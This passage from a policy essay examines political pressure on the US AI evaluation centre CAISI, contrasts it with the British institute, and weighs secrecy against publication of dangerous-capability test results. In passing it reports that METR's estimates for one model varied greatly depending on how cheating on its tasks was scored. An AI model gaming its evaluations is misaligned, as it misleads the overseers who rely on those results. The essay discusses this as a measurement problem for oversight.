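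Informal reporting is a poor way to gain influence, however. A formal arrangement would let Congress ask who approved a report and who requested a change, whereas under an informal one, an official with no legal responsibility for the centre may phone an evaluator and leave no record. This is more of a concern because Cairncross helped to impose the publication pause, advises the NSA on which models are covered, and would help supervise the centre's senior staff.

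### What the pressure changed

Pressure can affect who leads an evaluation body, what it tests, what it publishes and what it concludes. The American evidence is much better for some of these than for others:

| What can change | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Commerce replaced Burns within days, and the centre had no permanent director from July to at least November | Official confirmation of the changes, but not of the reasons |
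| Tests | Trump gave the new hacking benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The order itself. No public evidence shows that anyone stopped CAISI from running a particular test |
| Publication | Officials told CAISI to pause its reports | Several press reports with unnamed sources, and at least one later publication that shows the pause was not total |
| Conclusions | No known case of an altered finding | Weak, because outsiders can't compare drafts with final reports |

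An outsider reading the Kimi K3 assessment can't tell whether CAISI stopped running the propaganda tests or ran them and withheld the results, so the missing results could belong in either of two rows. Khanna asked about both future tests and publication.

The public knows of no finding that officials have altered, but this is only slightly reassuring. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that officials have altered a finding, and that the public would learn of an alteration only 20% of the time. Hearing nothing should reduce the estimate to about 8%. If the centre published its full methods and results, so that the public would learn of an alteration 80% of the time, hearing nothing would reduce it to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a government that doesn't interfere benefits from publication, which gives people a reason to believe the government.

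Evaluators might also alter a finding without being ordered to. The dispute over Iraq showed how hard it is to detect influence when analysts know which answer their leaders want. A CAISI scientist who remembers what happened to Burns might describe a weak result about an American model a little more gently, or decide that a borderline result needs another month of work. There is no evidence that anyone has done this.

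A government could press evaluators for either reassuring or alarming findings. An administration that wants American companies to release products quickly might prefer reassuring findings about their models. One in a dispute with a particular company might prefer alarming findings about that company, and alarming findings about Chinese models could help justify sanctions. Looking only for softened verdicts would therefore be a mistake.

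### What should stay secret

Governments have good reasons to classify part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Developers could train on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores less meaningful. A full record of a successful test might contain a working attack on software that hospitals still use. If the NSA based a task on an attack it had observed, publishing the task could reveal to a foreign government what the agency had seen. Developers may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if the government protects their trade secrets, as the June order says it should.

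These reasons mostly apply to the details. For example, the British institute published Mythos Preview's success rate on a simulated network, which is important for defenders to know and contains no instructions a criminal could use. A government can usually publish the verdict, the model version, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the main doubts without revealing how an attack worked. Sometimes it needs to delay even a short statement, such as when the statement would direct criminals to a model that anyone can download and defenders haven't yet fixed the flaws that model can exploit.

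When an evaluation's methods are secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in them. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of about 24 depending on how METR scored cheating, and readers knew this because METR published every version. If a secret evaluation had produced only one estimate, a policymaker might have relied on it without knowing how much the scoring rule mattered.

Officials can also quote a secret report selectively. For example, evaluators might report that a model took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and that they had only three days to test it. An official who wants to allow the release could truthfully announce that the model failed nine times out of ten, while one who wants to ban it could truthfully announce that the model can take over a company network by itself. Neither would have to mention the three-day limit. Publishing the report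 would not stop officials from quoting it selectively, but anyone could then read what they had left out.

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to protect themselves. A hospital that can't see the NSA's findings doesn't know whether a new model can defeat its defences. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter also sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The centre's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that weakened agencies and the influence of outside interests already make it hard to trust the government's oversight of AI. Secrecy makes it harder for people to check whether that distrust is justified.

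### The British institute

When ministers renamed the British institute in February 2025, they announced that it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. British politicians therefore also influence what their evaluators test, but they made this decision public and the institute continued to publish.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed the institute and moved it into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It is now at least as close to the head of government as CAISSI is:

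| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Part of NIST, with some staff reportedly answering to the White House | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Annual money | $10 million from Congress, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Roughly $80–90 million, judging from press comparisons |
| Staff | Fewer than a third as many as the British institute | More than three times as many as the American centre |
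| Publication | Largely stopped in June 2026 | Continues, with results for named American models |
| Power over developers | None of its own | None of its own |

The British institute published its Zero Energy results for OpenAI's two Astra models on 1 December, more than four months after the move, so working close to a country's leader evidently doesn't have to stop an evaluator from publishing. That closeness may even have helped the institute's standing. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Some of that difference probably comes from funding, since a larger staff can run more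 tests, and CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the companies did not report.

Britain is an imperfect model for the United States. Most of the companies whose systems the institute tests are American, so a worrying result does less harm to a British industry that ministers want to protect. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is an important exception. The institute's freedom also seems to depend on the government's continuing goodwill. If one prime minister can move it in a reorganisation, another could tell it to stop publishing. Outsiders also can't know how many results it already withholds.

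### Safeguards for government evaluators

Congress could give the American centre a basis in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would do so and authorise $20 million a year for the centre. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, and Transformer argues that the stability could help it attract staff. But a law that only established the centre would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. To do that, it would also have needed to give the centre the right to choose its tests and state its conclusions without anyone's approval.

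A fixed term for the director would protect against a different kind of pressure, the threat of dismissal. If the law set a five-year term and allowed dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, a director could publish an unwelcome result without expecting to be fired for it. Courts might strike down such a rule, because it is disputed how far the Constitution lets Congress limit a president's power to dismiss officials. A fixed term might not have saved Burns, since the department described him as still joining. It also wouldn't protect the scientists who write the reports unless the law covered them too.

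Publication by default would deal most directly with the June instruction. The centre would publish every verdict within, say, 60 days of finishing a test. An official who wanted to withhold a passage would have to identify it and sign a written reason. The evaluators would then state whether the missing material affected their conclusion, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its work. A congressional committee with security clearance would receive the full version, so officials could not hide an embarrassing finding by calling it sensitive. The main danger is that evaluators would write blandly if they knew everything would become public. Letting them attach a classified section, listed in the public version, would reduce this problem.

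The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside assessors for the NSA's benchmark, drawn from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and staff cleared to handle secrets. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI companies for money. But they do rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to catch a technical error than to resist political pressure from the government.

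A government has a harder time influencing another country's institute than its own. CAISI and the British institute have agreed to share research and testing, and they assessed Kimi K3 together. A joint report is a weaker check than two separate ones, because the two sides may compromise on the wording or share a mistake in the method. Each institute would do better to test the model with its own tools and record its verdict before seeing the other's. If the verdicts differed, the institutes could look for the cause, which might be politics but could also be one institute's better scaffold or larger computing budget.

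The British institute already provides some of this protection without a formal arrangement. If an American official claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't break into a well-defended network, anyone could point to the model's 12 successes on Zero Energy. A foreign institute can provide this protection only while developers let it test their models. It also can't repeat a benchmark that the NSA won't share, and allied governments may hesitate to contradict each other in public.

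Some of these changes may become easier in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's new committee leaders have promised extensive investigations of technology policy, including ties between the White House and the industry. A committee that can demand documents could ask for the instruction that stopped CAISI from publishing, and for drafts of CAISI's reports from before and after the instruction. Comparing the drafts would be the most direct way to find out whether anyone changed a conclusion.
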